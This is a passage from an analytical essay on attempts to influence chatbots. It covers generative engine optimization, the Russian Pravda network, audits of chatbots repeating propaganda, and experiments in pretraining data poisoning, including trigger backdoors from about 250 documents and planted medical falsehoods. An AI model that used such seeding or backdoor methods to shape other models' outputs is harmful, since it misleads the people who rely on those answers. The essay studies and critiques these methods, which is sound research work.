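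Commenters on the forum post disagree about how these rules apply. One objects that the plan would turn an encyclopedia into a propaganda tool. Another cites the ban on "meatpuppetry", which means recruiting like-minded people to influence decisions on Wikipedia. A defender replies that the ban covers recruiting people to win a dispute or a vote, and that inviting newcomers to work on a neglected subject is normal. The defender seems right about ordinary recruitment. The harder problem is that the post presents Wikipedia editing as a cheap way for advocacy organisations to influence AI systems. The individual edits may all be acceptable, but an organised campaign with that aim looks like the kind of involvement that editors should disclose under the guideline.

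Parscale avoids these difficulties by owning his websites. No host can object to what he publishes, and Wikipedia's policy suggests that people who want to persuade others use a blog. A state that registers its contractors, uses its own domains and keeps its output moderate can therefore meet three of the four tests while publishing slanted or false material.

### How writing for chatbots became ordinary business

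Commercial writing aimed at chatbots shows how such a practice can become normal. Marketers call it generative engine optimization, or GEO. It adapts search-engine optimization to get chatbots that search the web to mention or recommend a client. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the academic work to 2023, when researchers began testing ways of rewriting pages so that these systems would feature them more. Specialist companies now sell the service and track how often each chatbot names a client. Investors have put millions of dollars into these companies.

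Respectable institutions soon joined in. In May 2025, marketing experts told readers of Fortune (2025) that companies needed more branded content and more mentions on other people's sites. By August 2026, the University of Arizona's business school had published a guide for retailers, *How AI Search Is Reshaping Retail* (2026). In *Responsible Generative Engine Optimization*, Huang, Cheng and Zeng (2026) propose a method that keeps the facts consistent and raises a product's ranking "while reducing perceptions of manipulative intent", an effect a propagandist would also want.

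Politicians followed the marketers. According to The New York Times, a progressive group that recruits young candidates launched a tool in June 2026 that audits chatbots' answers about them. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's legislature, used it and added a page of questions and answers to his campaign site. A chatbot that had recommended his opponent then recommended him instead.

The abuses are just as well documented. The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* counted at least 60 ranked lists of e-commerce platforms on Shopify's blog, all of which put Shopify first. In China, where people call the abusive form "poisoning", state television asked an industry insider to promote a fitness wristband that didn't exist. He generated more than ten fake articles, and within days two AI models ranked the wristband highly, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers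 Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026).

Before the American midterm elections of 2026, one man used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a reference site meant to influence chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes tests by The Washington Post in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent. The newspaper also found numerous mistakes on the site, including a claim, repeated by Copilot, that a senator had supported a bill that passed before he took office. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT also drew on these pro-Democratic sites, whose owners are unknown, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

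Google did not extend its spam policies to attempts to manipulate AI answers until June 2026, according to Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers*. The article also cites a Cornell Tech preprint in which 13 planted words put a recommendation into 38 to 51 percent of an AI research agent's sessions. The Cornell team found no reliable defence that preserved the quality of results.

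This history supports the legitimacy argument only in part. GEO became normal within about three years, and abuse spread alongside it. But the main cause was surely that customers had started asking chatbots what to buy, and companies would have followed them without encouragement from essayists. GEO also gives quick results. Caucus AI, a political research company, found that new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes. Seeding training data gives no such quick result to show a client, so it is much harder to sell and may never become as large an industry.

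### Who would wait for permission?

One objection to the legitimacy argument is that states don't need anyone's approval. Israel signed its first contract with Clock Tower X for $6 million, and the Quincy Institute puts the later one at $46.5 million. Disapproval has not stopped the work, although Attack of the Fanboy reports that some Israeli officials consider the country's public-diplomacy spending a waste. A government may also have more direct ways to influence a model. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed treating AI companies' steering of chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" as possible consumer fraud. The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* points out that the Trump administration would decide what counts as ideological. If Alexander is right that company training overrides the corpus on sensitive subjects,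 such pressure should influence chatbots more than any number of websites would.

States can still benefit indirectly when a practice becomes respectable, because reputable customers fund an industry that also serves propagandists. The Hanover Institute's site originally included a file to help AI systems read it, linked to Res, a company that sells GEO. The Israeli campaign apparently had access to a ready-made commercial product. Essays about writing for future models did not create that market, but a similar one for training data could grow if enough reputable organisations became customers.

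Approval matters more to people with a reputation to lose, such as established companies, universities, charities and candidates for office. They seldom publish outright fabrications, so each of them would probably do less harm than a propaganda agency, but there are many more of them. Lloyd's case shows how easily they can end up going against a site's rules. The tool he used rated his presence on Wikipedia as inadequate and recommended changes, although Wikipedia's guideline tells candidates and their staff not to edit articles about themselves. A meat producers' trade association might likewise consider paying for edits, and Wikipedia would require its paid editors to name their employer and client. An association that cared about its reputation might comply or might decide against the project, and seeing a charity do the same thing openly would make it easier to go ahead.

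## What propaganda networks were already doing

A state propaganda agency has little reputation to lose, so it doesn't need charities or columnists to make seeding respectable. Advocates could still have given it the idea, unless it was already writing for models when Gwern and Cowen made their appeals. The Pravda network, the usual example of LLM grooming, was publishing thousands of articles a day by then. It is harder to establish whether its operators had models in mind, and nobody has yet shown that training on their pages taught a model anything.

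### The growth of the Pravda network

The network grew out of a group of websites that covered local news in Russia and Ukraine. According to VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, these sites began to target occupied parts of Ukraine the day after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and later the Western countries that supported Ukraine. By the end of 2023 the group included at least 193 sites. VIGINUM has traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

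The sites that call themselves Pravda, the Russian word for truth, are the branch aimed mainly at foreign audiences. Researchers give different dates for when it started. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gives April 2022. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) gives February 2023. They probably count different sites, since NewsGuard includes about 40 Russian-language ones aimed at Ukrainian cities and regions, which the American Sunlight Project treats as a separate branch. The difference matters because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and only sites launched after that could have been a response to it.

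The network kept growing after it was exposed. A few weeks after VIGINUM's report, the European Digital Media Observatory and several fact-checking organisations reported that it had expanded significantly in the European Union (EDMO, 2024). The original five web addresses had become 59 by June 2024 and 182 by early 2025, although many of these redirect to one another and the American Sunlight Project counted 97 distinct sites. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), published by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the spread to more countries in Africa and Asia. A site for Syria appeared shortly after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

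The sites republish automatically translated articles and posts from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, and do no reporting of their own.

Most accounts put the network's output at 3.6 million articles a year, which is a rough estimate. The American Sunlight Project counted the articles that ten of the 97 sites published over 48 hours, then scaled up. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half the articles in the sample. The sample also left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the true total may well be higher. NewsGuard gives the figure as the number of articles published in 2024, although the counts come from January and February 2025.

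The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, another research group, put the network's output at about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025, according to Pulse-Z. The 2024 rate would give about 2.2 million articles for the year. Output on the German-language site, however, has fallen. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the German broadcaster NDR found more than 800,000 articles published there since June 2023. That averages about 730 a day, but by June 2026 the site was publishing only about 100 a day.

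### Signs that the network writes for machines

Hardly anybody reads these sites. The one aimed at the United States received 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, scrolling often fails, and photographs overlap the text. Translation errors go uncorrected. One Chinese article refers to the BRICS group of countries as "BRIKS", a spelling carried over from Russian. Russian propagandists can attract far more readers when they want to. NewsGuard puts the audience of the state broadcaster RT's website at 14.4 million visitors a month.

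The American Sunlight Project concludes that the sites' most likely audience is search-engine crawlers and the programs that collect text for language models. The NDR journalist who analysed the German site reached a similar view. Both infer the purpose from how the sites look and who visits them. Neither the American Sunlight Project nor NewsGuard cites an internal document or a statement by TigerWeb about AI.

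A low-budget operation that wanted human readers and failed to get them would also produce bad websites with few readers. The American Sunlight Project itself suggests two other motives, which could coexist with grooming. One is to saturate the web so that people come across the material in search results or on other sites. The other is to make a claim more believable by having it appear in several seemingly independent places. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) provides some evidence of success, documenting links to the network in Wikipedia's source lists and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. Wikipedia citations could also carry the network's claims into training data, but they would be just as useful to an operator who only wanted human readers.

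VIGINUM had already noticed that the sites used search-engine optimisation, which the American Sunlight Project takes as another sign of grooming. That practice is much older than chatbots, so its use is weak evidence that the operators had AI in mind. The volume of pages could also have a financial explanation. Russian disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, according to *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). A contractor who had to show results might publish millions of pages even if no person or model read them.

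### Dougan's remarks and the order of events

John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, has stated the idea most clearly. At a roundtable there on 27 January 2025, he told Russian officials that spreading the same message through diverse sources "affects future AI". By pushing Russian narratives, he said, "we can actually change worldwide AI."

Dougan also complained that no good AI models existed for amplifying Russian news, because developers had trained them all on Western media, and he called for training "from the Russian perspective". That could equally mean building a Russian model or seeding a Western one. President Putin had made a similar complaint about Western models in November 2023, and his answer was to put more money into Russian AI research. NewsGuard describes Dougan only as the source of some of the stories that the Pravda network republishes,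 not as running the network. His remarks show that at least one propagandist had thought of influencing models and had recommended it to officials, but not that TigerWeb was doing it.

Dougan had some reason for confidence. In June 2024 NewsGuard had found that ten leading chatbots repeated his fabricated stories in 32 percent of answers. The chatbots cited his fake local-news sites as sources, which suggests they retrieved the stories while answering rather than learning them in training. The American Sunlight Project, however, takes the finding as a sign that Russian disinformation was probably already in the training data.

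The table sets these dates beside the best-known calls to write for models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Launch of the Pravda network, according to NewsGuard |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Launch of the network, according to the American Sunlight Project |
| February 2024 | VIGINUM exposes the network |
| June 2024 | NewsGuard finds chatbots repeating Dougan's stories |
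| November 2024 | Gwern argues for writing for models on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast |
| January 2025 | Cowen's column appears, and Dougan speaks in Moscow |
| February 2025 | The American Sunlight Project coins the term LLM grooming |
| March 2025 | NewsGuard publishes its audit of the Pravda network |

Whichever starting date is right, the network had been running for well over a year when Gwern gave his interview, so he and Cowen cannot have prompted its launch or its method of copying and translating in bulk. In this case, the best-known example, their appeals added nothing to $A$, the number of serious attempts.

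The dates don't rule out a later influence. The network's output rose steeply between 2024 and May 2025, after both appeals, but it had also survived exposure by VIGINUM and attracted worldwide publicity as a threat to AI. Timing alone is weak evidence. For example, Common Crawl began archiving much more of the English-language Pravda site in November 2024, the month of Gwern's interview, but probably because its crawler had started to score the site more highly.

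The order of events also settles nothing about manipulators who appeared later, such as Clock Tower X.

### What chatbots repeat when they search

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit did more than anything else to convince people that the network was succeeding. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. For each claim, testers asked a neutral question, then one that assumed the claim was true, and then posed as someone trying to generate misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55 percent of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22 percent and did neither in 18.22 percent.

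Only 56 of the answers, about 12 percent, linked to Pravda articles that contained the falsehoods. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which partly explains why so few did. But the network republishes stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot could also have picked up the same claim from RT or from a page quoting a Telegram channel.

At least some of the repetition came from retrieval. One of the claims, based on a staged video, was that soldiers of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. Four chatbots repeated it, and one cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published the audit on 6 March. A model could hardly have been trained on that article and released within two weeks, so the chatbots must have found it by searching.

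NewsGuard begins its report by describing an attack on chatbots' "retrieved data" but later explains grooming as saturating the training data with disinformation. Some news outlets reported only the second version, as in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard's audit included no test that could support that headline.

Six weeks later, Alyukov and colleagues ran a similar test for the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review and got a very different result. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four sessions of each chatbot in each city. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Another five were based on very specific claims on Pravda sites, with names and places too obscure for fact-checkers to have covered. The last three were about well-known falsehoods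 that reputable media had often debunked.

Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported the false claim. Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5 percent. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four used the links to support a falsehood. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation outlet, but about a third treated the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

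The proportion of obscure questions explains little of the gap between 33 and 5 percent. Even if all 21 bad answers had come from the ten narrow questions, the rate for those questions would have been under 7 percent. How the questions were asked probably matters more. A third of NewsGuard's prompts came from a tester who was trying to produce misinformation. Those prompts could in principle account for almost all the repetition NewsGuard found, but not all of it, because six chatbots accepted the false premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" NewsGuard didn't break down its results by type of prompt, so we can't tell from its report how often an ordinary user would get a false answer.

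The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim, even with a warning to be careful. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also accuse NewsGuard of confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules put debunks in a separate category, so this criticism applies mainly to answers that repeated a claim with a warning. The choice of chatbots may also have contributed to the difference, because the later study did not test six of NewsGuard's ten.

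Publicity might have improved some chatbot answers. NewsGuard's report attracted wide coverage, which gave chatbots better sources to find when asked about the false claims it cited. In November 2025, a writer at the University of Technology Sydney asked ChatGPT and Copilot about two of these claims, and both chatbots called them false and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). The writer describes this as anecdotal, but it is what one would expect if reliable pages had filled the gap.

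Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain most of what they saw. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to very specific questions the researchers wrote themselves. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links across all kinds of questions.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because data voids are also where grooming should work best. A network that copies everything will end up with the only pages on many obscure subjects, whether or not it targets them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could aim at data voids, but they expect such a campaign to publish more niche material and less of what Western media already cover. They may be right about what TigerWeb intends, but that matters less to someone who asks about an obscure subject and gets a Pravda story in reply.

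Audits from 2026 suggest that results still depend heavily on the questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in which researchers wrote 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and concludes that the chatbots did surprisingly well. NDR found Pravda among the cited sources in only two of 30 queries.

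The British think tank Demos took 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation that poses as a human rights group (Euronews, 2026). Miller, one of the study's leaders, writes in *AI Manipulation* that five models gave 3,000 answers in total. About 17 percent of the answers supported or amplified the claims. Another 31 percent used the material without naming its source, and 52 percent refuted it (InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026). Miller says the study concerns retrieval, not training.

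The highest rate is still the 70 percent that the Global Disinformation Index found for data voids, but many of those answers warned the reader that the claim was contested. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, or roughly 20 percent of all answers. Mistral did so in 48 percent, or roughly 34 percent of all answers. Mistral was also inconsistent. When testers asked it eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, the answers ranged from a flat yes to saying that no evidence existed.

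The same group tested an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites turned up in the searches behind 30 of 34 answers without the list, and behind only one answer with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The test is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that blocking a site may achieve little when other sites carry the same story.

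Chatbots can also send human readers to such sites. 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports web-traffic data in which Claude supplied nearly 10 percent of referrals to a Pravda site in the last three months of 2025. The site has few visitors, so that could be a small number of people.

### What has reached the training data

These audits can't show whether models have absorbed the network's claims in training. In April 2026, DFRLab looked for more direct evidence in *Pravda in the pipeline*. Its researchers searched Common Crawl for material from several influence operations, then checked whether a model could recite any of it.

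In November 2024 the whole Common Crawl archive contained 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it contained about 40,000. Developers had collected most of the training text for the chatbots audited in 2025 before this increase, so training on Common Crawl can't have contributed much to the 33 percent that NewsGuard reported. A developer could still have gathered Pravda pages with its own crawler.

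DFRLab predicts that the new concentration of propaganda will "almost certainly" skew future answers about Russian foreign policy, but it has not measured any such effect. Each monthly release of Common Crawl holds roughly 2 billion items, so even if one contained all 40,000 pages, they would make up about 0.002 percent of it. They would make up a far larger share of the text about an obscure Ukrainian village. DFRLab also cites the 250-document experiment, but that experiment tested a backdoor rather than a change in how a model describes a war.

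To find out what a model had memorised, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. Meta released this large model without post-training, which makes it more suitable for this test than an ordinary chatbot, because post-training can hide what a model has memorised.

The model completed a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. This is good evidence that Llama's training data included Russian state propaganda. It is much weaker evidence of seeding, because RT writes for a large human audience and other sites probably copied the article. The completion also doesn't show that the model would present the article's claims as true. The training data may have included many rebuttals, and DFRLab did not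 test how a chatbot built on the model would answer questions about the laboratories.

The researchers had no such success with Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of Doppelgänger's websites, Reliable Russian News, during 2023, but the model reproduced none of the material they tested. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities, because models can learn from text they can't reproduce. It does show that having thousands of pages in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee a detectable result.

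Researchers have not properly tested the Pravda network itself. Llama's training data stops in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles and long before Common Crawl collected many of them. DFRLab chose the model because few developers release such large models without post-training. A later model of similar size, also released without post-training, would let the researchers test Pravda articles directly. Comparing its answers with those of a model trained without the articles would be an even better test.

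Propaganda's influence may also vary by language. DFRLab expects it to be greater in languages with less training text. 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes an audit by Policy Genome, a Ukrainian initiative, that asked six models about seven Russian narratives in English, Ukrainian and Russian. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, endorsed propaganda in two of its seven Russian answers (29 percent) and in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. This is a small sample, and the audit doesn't show whether training or later adjustment produced the two answers.

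Yandex's assistant, Alice, gave the Kremlin's version in 86 percent of its answers in Russian. In one recorded case, it first wrote that Russian troops were responsible for the massacre in Bucha, then replaced the answer with a refusal. The replacement looks like a control that a Russian company added to its own product, which outsiders could not have produced by publishing web pages.

### Manipulators who may not have had the idea

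Glassbridge, which Google identified in 2024, is a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media under other names. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had indexed many of the group's websites but had captured none of the article text on the pages DFRLab checked, because the sites load their text in a way the archive's crawler can't handle. This is DFRLab's most useful finding for judging the advocates, because an operator trying to get into training data would probably have noticed and fixed the problem. Glassbridge's designers evidently built the sites for human visitors or didn't think about crawlers.

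The material from this operation that did reach Llama arrived by accident. Glassbridge sites also carry paid press releases in plain text. The model could reproduce one from a Chinese state broadcaster about a documentary on the Iraq War, as well as the telephone numbers of some of the firms. DFRLab's tests therefore showed that the model had memorised a state broadcaster's article and some routine press releases, but not that it had learned anything from a site built for deception.

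Not every state-backed operation was already seeding training data, so the suggestion to write for models could have been new to some of them. Even so, an essay by Gwern or Cowen would not have explained what was wrong with Glassbridge's websites. DFRLab's report does explain it, and any competent web developer could have done the same.

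## How few documents can change a model

In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities reported that for one kind of data poisoning, the poisoned share of the training data hardly matters. About 250 documents were enough, even when the rest of the corpus grew more than twentyfold. Most earlier research had measured an attacker's task as a share of the training data, which made small shares seem harmless. The 40,000 Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl, for example, would make up about 0.002 percent of one monthly release. The 2025 finding is the best reason to think that one person with a website could alter a model, but it concerns a hidden reaction to a rare phrase, which is a different task from changing what a model says about a war.

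### The older assumption

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues usually assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each and tried four attacks. Three were backdoors, meant to make a model respond to a trigger by producing gibberish, revealing private text from its instructions, or complying with harmful requests. The fourth, belief manipulation, needed no trigger and was meant to make the model prefer one product to another or get a fact wrong for any user.

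Every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor survived even when the planted text made up 0.001 percent of the data.

If poisoning a model requires a fixed share of its training data, an attacker needs more text as training sets grow. At 0.1 percent, a corpus of a trillion tokens would require a billion poisoned tokens. Developers generally train larger models on more text, so each new generation would then be harder to poison. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test this because they trained all their models on the same amount of text.

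### The experiment with 72 models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the amount of ordinary text while keeping the number of planted documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had recommended for making the best use of computing power. The smallest model was therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team inserted 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random points in each corpus.

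They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which changed the quantity of ordinary text without changing the model. They ran each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

As in the earlier study, the planted documents taught a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. Researchers can detect gibberish as soon as pretraining ends, but they can measure many other backdoors only after further training. To test each model, the team had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how random the text looks. When perplexity rose by 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

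With 100 planted documents, the backdoor did not work. With 250, it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the figure that people often quote for the 13-billion-weight model:

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data, about 22 times their share of the largest model's. If an attacker had needed to supply 0.1 percent of the largest model's training data, that would have meant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length.

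The results varied more across model sizes than the word "constant" suggests. In Anthropic's charts, the smallest model's perplexity had risen by about 240 at the end of the 250-document runs, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished fairly close together. The charts also show the two largest models starting to respond after roughly 100 to 125 planted documents, which explains why 100 was not quite enough. The threshold for this backdoor is therefore between 100 and 250 documents, and the team did not try to locate it exactly.

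Ordinary text seems to have diluted the planted documents only weakly. The smallest model learned the backdoor after about the same number of planted documents whether it was trained on half or twice the usual amount of text. This makes it less likely that the number needed stayed constant across model sizes because larger models, which learn more from each example, offset the dilution from their additional training text.

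### Other behaviours and later training

To check that the result wasn't limited to gibberish, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, an open family of research models, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of planted examples in the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on.

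The arrangement of the planted examples had some effect on how many were needed. A model processes text in batches and adjusts its weights after each one. When the team packed more planted examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it must make a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. In one test, four batches made up entirely of planted examples, about 4,000 in all, were enough whether the model was a quarter of the way through its training, halfway or almost finished. So even when the number needed does not grow with the corpus, it can be very different from 250 for another behaviour or training method.

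The team found much the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For Llama, if $k$ is the number of planted examples and $n$ the total number of examples, this formula fitted the results:

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

By this formula, an 80 percent success rate takes about 30 planted examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results. The number of planted examples needed also depended on the developer's settings. In a test of making GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German, it rose from 20 to 90 as the team reduced how far the model's weights moved at each training step.

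These fine-tuning results matter less for corpus seeding than the pretraining results, because developers choose their fine-tuning data privately. A saboteur would need access to the data or to a contractor who supplies it.

Further training on clean text weakened the backdoors. The Pythia model's switching to German declined slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps. The rate of decline varied with how the team had distributed the planted examples. In a separate test, the decline slowed as training went on, so part of the backdoor remained. Clean training also made the model less likely to react to phrases that resembled the trigger, which would make the remaining backdoor harder to discover by accident. Clean examples weakened backdoors more during fine-tuning. When all the planted examples came early in Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced their effect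 almost to zero.

### What the experiment leaves open

The largest model in the experiment was small by current standards. The Llama model that DFRLab tested for traces of propaganda has about 31 times as many weights, 405 billion, and developers now train on trillions of tokens. Souly and colleagues argue that larger models will be easier to poison, because their training sets take in more of the web while the number of documents an attacker needs stays about the same. That is a reasonable extrapolation from the experiment, but Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether the number stays about the same in larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

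The experiment also stopped before realistic post-training. As a small substitute, described in an appendix, Souly and colleagues took models that had the German-switching backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. This test favours the defender because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does may not train against it.

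Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training is mixed. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived when poisoned text made up 0.001 percent of the training data. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that is a million tokens, more than twice as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful requests mostly disappeared. Souly and colleagues also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors by fine-tuning, which someone who only publishes web pages cannot do.

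More complex behaviour seems to need more planted text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a more complex triggered behaviour could survive post-training in models with up to 4 billion weights. But when they reduced the planted text from 0.1 percent of the corpus to 2,500 documents, the proportion of test prompts that ever produced the behaviour fell from 20 to 1.4 percent. The 1.4 percent figure comes from a single training run. Even this weak effect took ten times as many documents as the gibberish experiment. The models were also smaller than Souly and colleagues' largest, so the study doesn't show whether 250 documents would affect a model of today's size.

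### Why a trigger is easier to teach than a belief

If a poisoner invents a trigger phrase that appears on no other page, nothing else in the corpus trains the model to continue it differently, and adding another trillion tokens of ordinary text doesn't change that. The model only needs enough examples to learn the association. This probably explains much of why the number of poisoned documents mattered rather than their share of the corpus.

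A claim about a well-known event is different because the corpus already contains text that contradicts it. Suppose that $N$ documents give the usual answer to a question and a propagandist adds $k$ documents that give another. If a model simply reproduced the proportions it had read, it would give the propagandist's answer with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+N}.$$

An invented trigger appears in no existing documents, so $N$ is zero. For a subject with 100,000 existing documents, 250 new ones would make the model give the false answer about 0.25 percent of the time. For an obscure village with only 50 existing documents, the same 250 would make it give the false answer 83 percent of the time.

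Real models don't reproduce proportions this exactly. They draw on related knowledge, so a false report about a village may conflict with what a model has learned about the surrounding region. Post-training also changes their answers. But the formula shows why a campaign's share of the whole corpus is a poor guide to its influence.

A rare trigger is also of little use to most propagandists, because they want to reach people who ask ordinary questions and will never type the phrase. A saboteur might be satisfied with a model that fails only when it encounters the trigger, for example in a page it retrieves. But a government that wants chatbots to defend its foreign policy needs something closer to Zhang and colleagues' belief manipulation, which works on anyone who asks about the subject.

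The share does seem to matter for someone who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much perplexity on ordinary text increased when a portion of the training data was corrupt. Their results roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\Delta$ is the relative increase, $\varepsilon$ is the corrupt share, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Under this formula, doubling the corrupt share multiplies the damage by $2^{a}$. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than researchers who study backdoors, and they didn't test any backdoors themselves. General damage of this kind would also be easier for a developer to notice than a backdoor, because it shows up in ordinary use.

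### Experiments with false claims

In the best-known study of planted falsehoods, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training collection, by adding false medical text written by AI. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the team works, replacing as little as 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful answers. Standard tests for comparing medical models did not detect the problem. The team therefore built a program that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships, and in a simulation it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content.

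The experiment with false medical advice is more relevant to propaganda than the gibberish experiment, because false advice can reach anyone who asks about the subject. It also suggests that false claims don't need to make up a large part of the whole corpus. The Pile holds about 800 gigabytes of text, so 0.001 percent of it is 8 megabytes, or more than a million words. The Hanover Institute, the fake think tank promoting Israel, published nearly half that much in nine days.

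However, the attack concentrated on medical topics, where the false text would have been a much larger share of the training text. Harmful answers became more frequent, but the model may still have given the right advice most of the time. Even occasional bad advice could harm a patient, but a propagandist would probably want a more dependable change.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested models' preferences between pairs of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on corpora that included text favouring one company in each pair. They then gave each model pairs of new statements that differed only in which company they praised, and recorded how often it rated the statement praising the favoured company as more likely. A score of 50 percent meant no overall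 preference.

The table shows the results for the largest model, averaged over three pairs of companies. The number of planted tokens is calculated from the corpus size, about 52 billion tokens.

| Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
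| 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

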